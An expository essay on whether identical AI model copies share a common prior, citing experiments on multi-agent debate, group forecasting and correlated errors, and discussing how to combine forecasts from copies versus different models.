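If Dick and Jane have the same weights and have read the same text, neither has any evidence to offer the other. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves, for a simple model of such debates, that debating doesn't change the expected probability of the right answer. In the model, each copy keeps a tally of support for each possible answer. It picks an answer at random in proportion to the tally, then adds a point for each answer it sees from the others. If every copy starts with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and sees five answers, on average three will be right. That makes the average tally 9 to 6, so the expected probability of the right answer stays at .6.

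The theorem requires that the average belief of the copies an agent listens to equals the agent's own. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that this holds when all agents start with the same prior and see the same answers. But it also shows that if copies report their confidence, and are more confident when they are right, giving more weight to confident answers makes the right answer gain support on average.

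Experiments broadly agree with the theorem. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. They scored each group with a logarithmic penalty on the probability it gave to what happened. When all members had the same background material, the penalty for three copies of one model rose from .525 to .545, which could be chance. For a mixed group of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, it fell from .501 to .481. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, also found that discussion helped mixed groups but not copies, in tasks that included counting disks in a jar from a photograph.

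In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team of copies by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated, although their answers moved further apart. The growing agreement was therefore a misleading sign of accuracy.

A common prior should help most when copies have different evidence, but none of this tests that case. Schneider and Schramm tried to test it by giving each copy separate facts, and again found no gain from discussion. But the facts themselves hadn't improved the forecasts, so the copies had little useful information to share. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes more encouraging work, in which agents with different evidence revised their views more substantially and conformed less to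 the group than agents with identical evidence.

Begin and colleagues let ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet instead. Each started with 100 dollars and kept its winnings from one question to the next. The market favoured the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy, and markets of up to 40 copies did no better. Betting moves wealth towards better forecasters, but these copies differed mostly by luck.

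The trades between copies are no evidence that the copies had different priors. People who share a prior should not trade when their only reason to do so is private information. But the experimenters' rule made each copy bet whenever its stated confidence exceeded the price, so random variation in those statements was enough to produce trades.

### Why correlated answers don't reveal a prior

Begin and colleagues' data give a good reason not to treat error correlations as a measure of shared priors. All the copies in each test had identical weights, yet the correlation between their errors fell from .85 to .21 as the researchers increased the randomness with which the model picks words. The correlation also depended on the stage of training. In one model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from .56 to .80 after preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others.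 The correlation tracked how concentrated the copies' answers were. If identical weights amount to a shared prior, the copies had one in every test, however strongly their errors were correlated.

Similar answers don't show that models share a prior, either. Two Bayesian agents with different priors give nearly the same answers once they have seen enough of the same evidence, and models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Models can also make the same errors because a question is misleading or its official answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for wrong official answers and found that removing suspect questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent.

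More basically, a model may not have a coherent prior to share. Gorbett and colleagues presented pairs of claims, exactly one of which was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more, and models sometimes accepted both. Answers also depend on the prompt's wording. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, revising the prompt but keeping the same questions reduced the average error by a fifth of an order of magnitude in the models tested with both versions.

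Suppose Dick and Jane are exact copies of one AI model. We ask Dick for the probability that E will happen, and he answers .3. We ask Jane for the probability that E won't happen, and she answers .8, which implies .2 for E. Dick would buy a ticket that pays $1 if E happens for 25 cents, Jane would sell him one at that price, and each would expect to gain 5 cents. They therefore fail the betting test for a common prior, even though they have the same weights and evidence. The fault is in the model, since a single copy asked both questions would give probabilities that add up to 1.1.

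A direct test would need coherent probabilities for one agreed set of states. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines a "prior distance" between agents that is zero exactly when a common prior exists. It also recounts Aaronson's result that two agents with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages that grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), however many states there are. Copies with a coherent shared prior could therefore settle their differences in fairly few messages, but the result doesn't guarantee this for copies whose answers depend on the wording.

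### When the range is too narrow

Whether members are copies affects how a group should combine their forecasts, because averaging counts each copy as a separate member. If Dick gives E probability .1 and Jane, now a different model, gives it .3, their average is .2. Add eight more copies of Dick and the average drops to .12, although the group has learned almost nothing. The convex hull still runs from .1 to .3. It ignores how many members hold a view, which is an advantage when most of them are duplicates, though it looked like a weakness when they were independent experts.

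The hull has the opposite problem when all the members are copies, because it can be narrow for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results show how large this problem can be, although they concern estimates of quantities, not probabilities. In a typical team of five copies, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of about 1.6, while the team's combined answer was off by a factor of nearly 180 on average. After debate, the middle half spanned about 3 per cent, and the error was almost as large as before. A group that treated the range of its members' answers as the range of reasonable answers would be far too confident.

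Adding different models widens the range, and the most useful addition need not be the most accurate model. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. The best one used two forecasts from a model with extra training in forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out hurt the combination most because its forecasts were less like the others'.

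But even a varied group may share errors that averaging cannot remove. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast events without searching the web. On 94 questions resolved after the models' training, the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of .313, worse than the .25 from always answering one half. A formula fitted to 160 earlier questions reduced the error to .241, though much of the gain came from a few questions. The formula gave nine models negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the group's forecast. Such a formula can give a probability outside the convex hull of the models' forecasts.

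That kind of correction needs a record of past questions with known answers, and it removes only some of the error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a simple correction to past errors, it removed most models' general tendency to guess too high, but the errors specific to each question remained. A group of copies could use its record to set how much wider its set of priors should be than the range of its members' forecasts, but the record still wouldn't show whether the truth was likely to lie above or below those forecasts.
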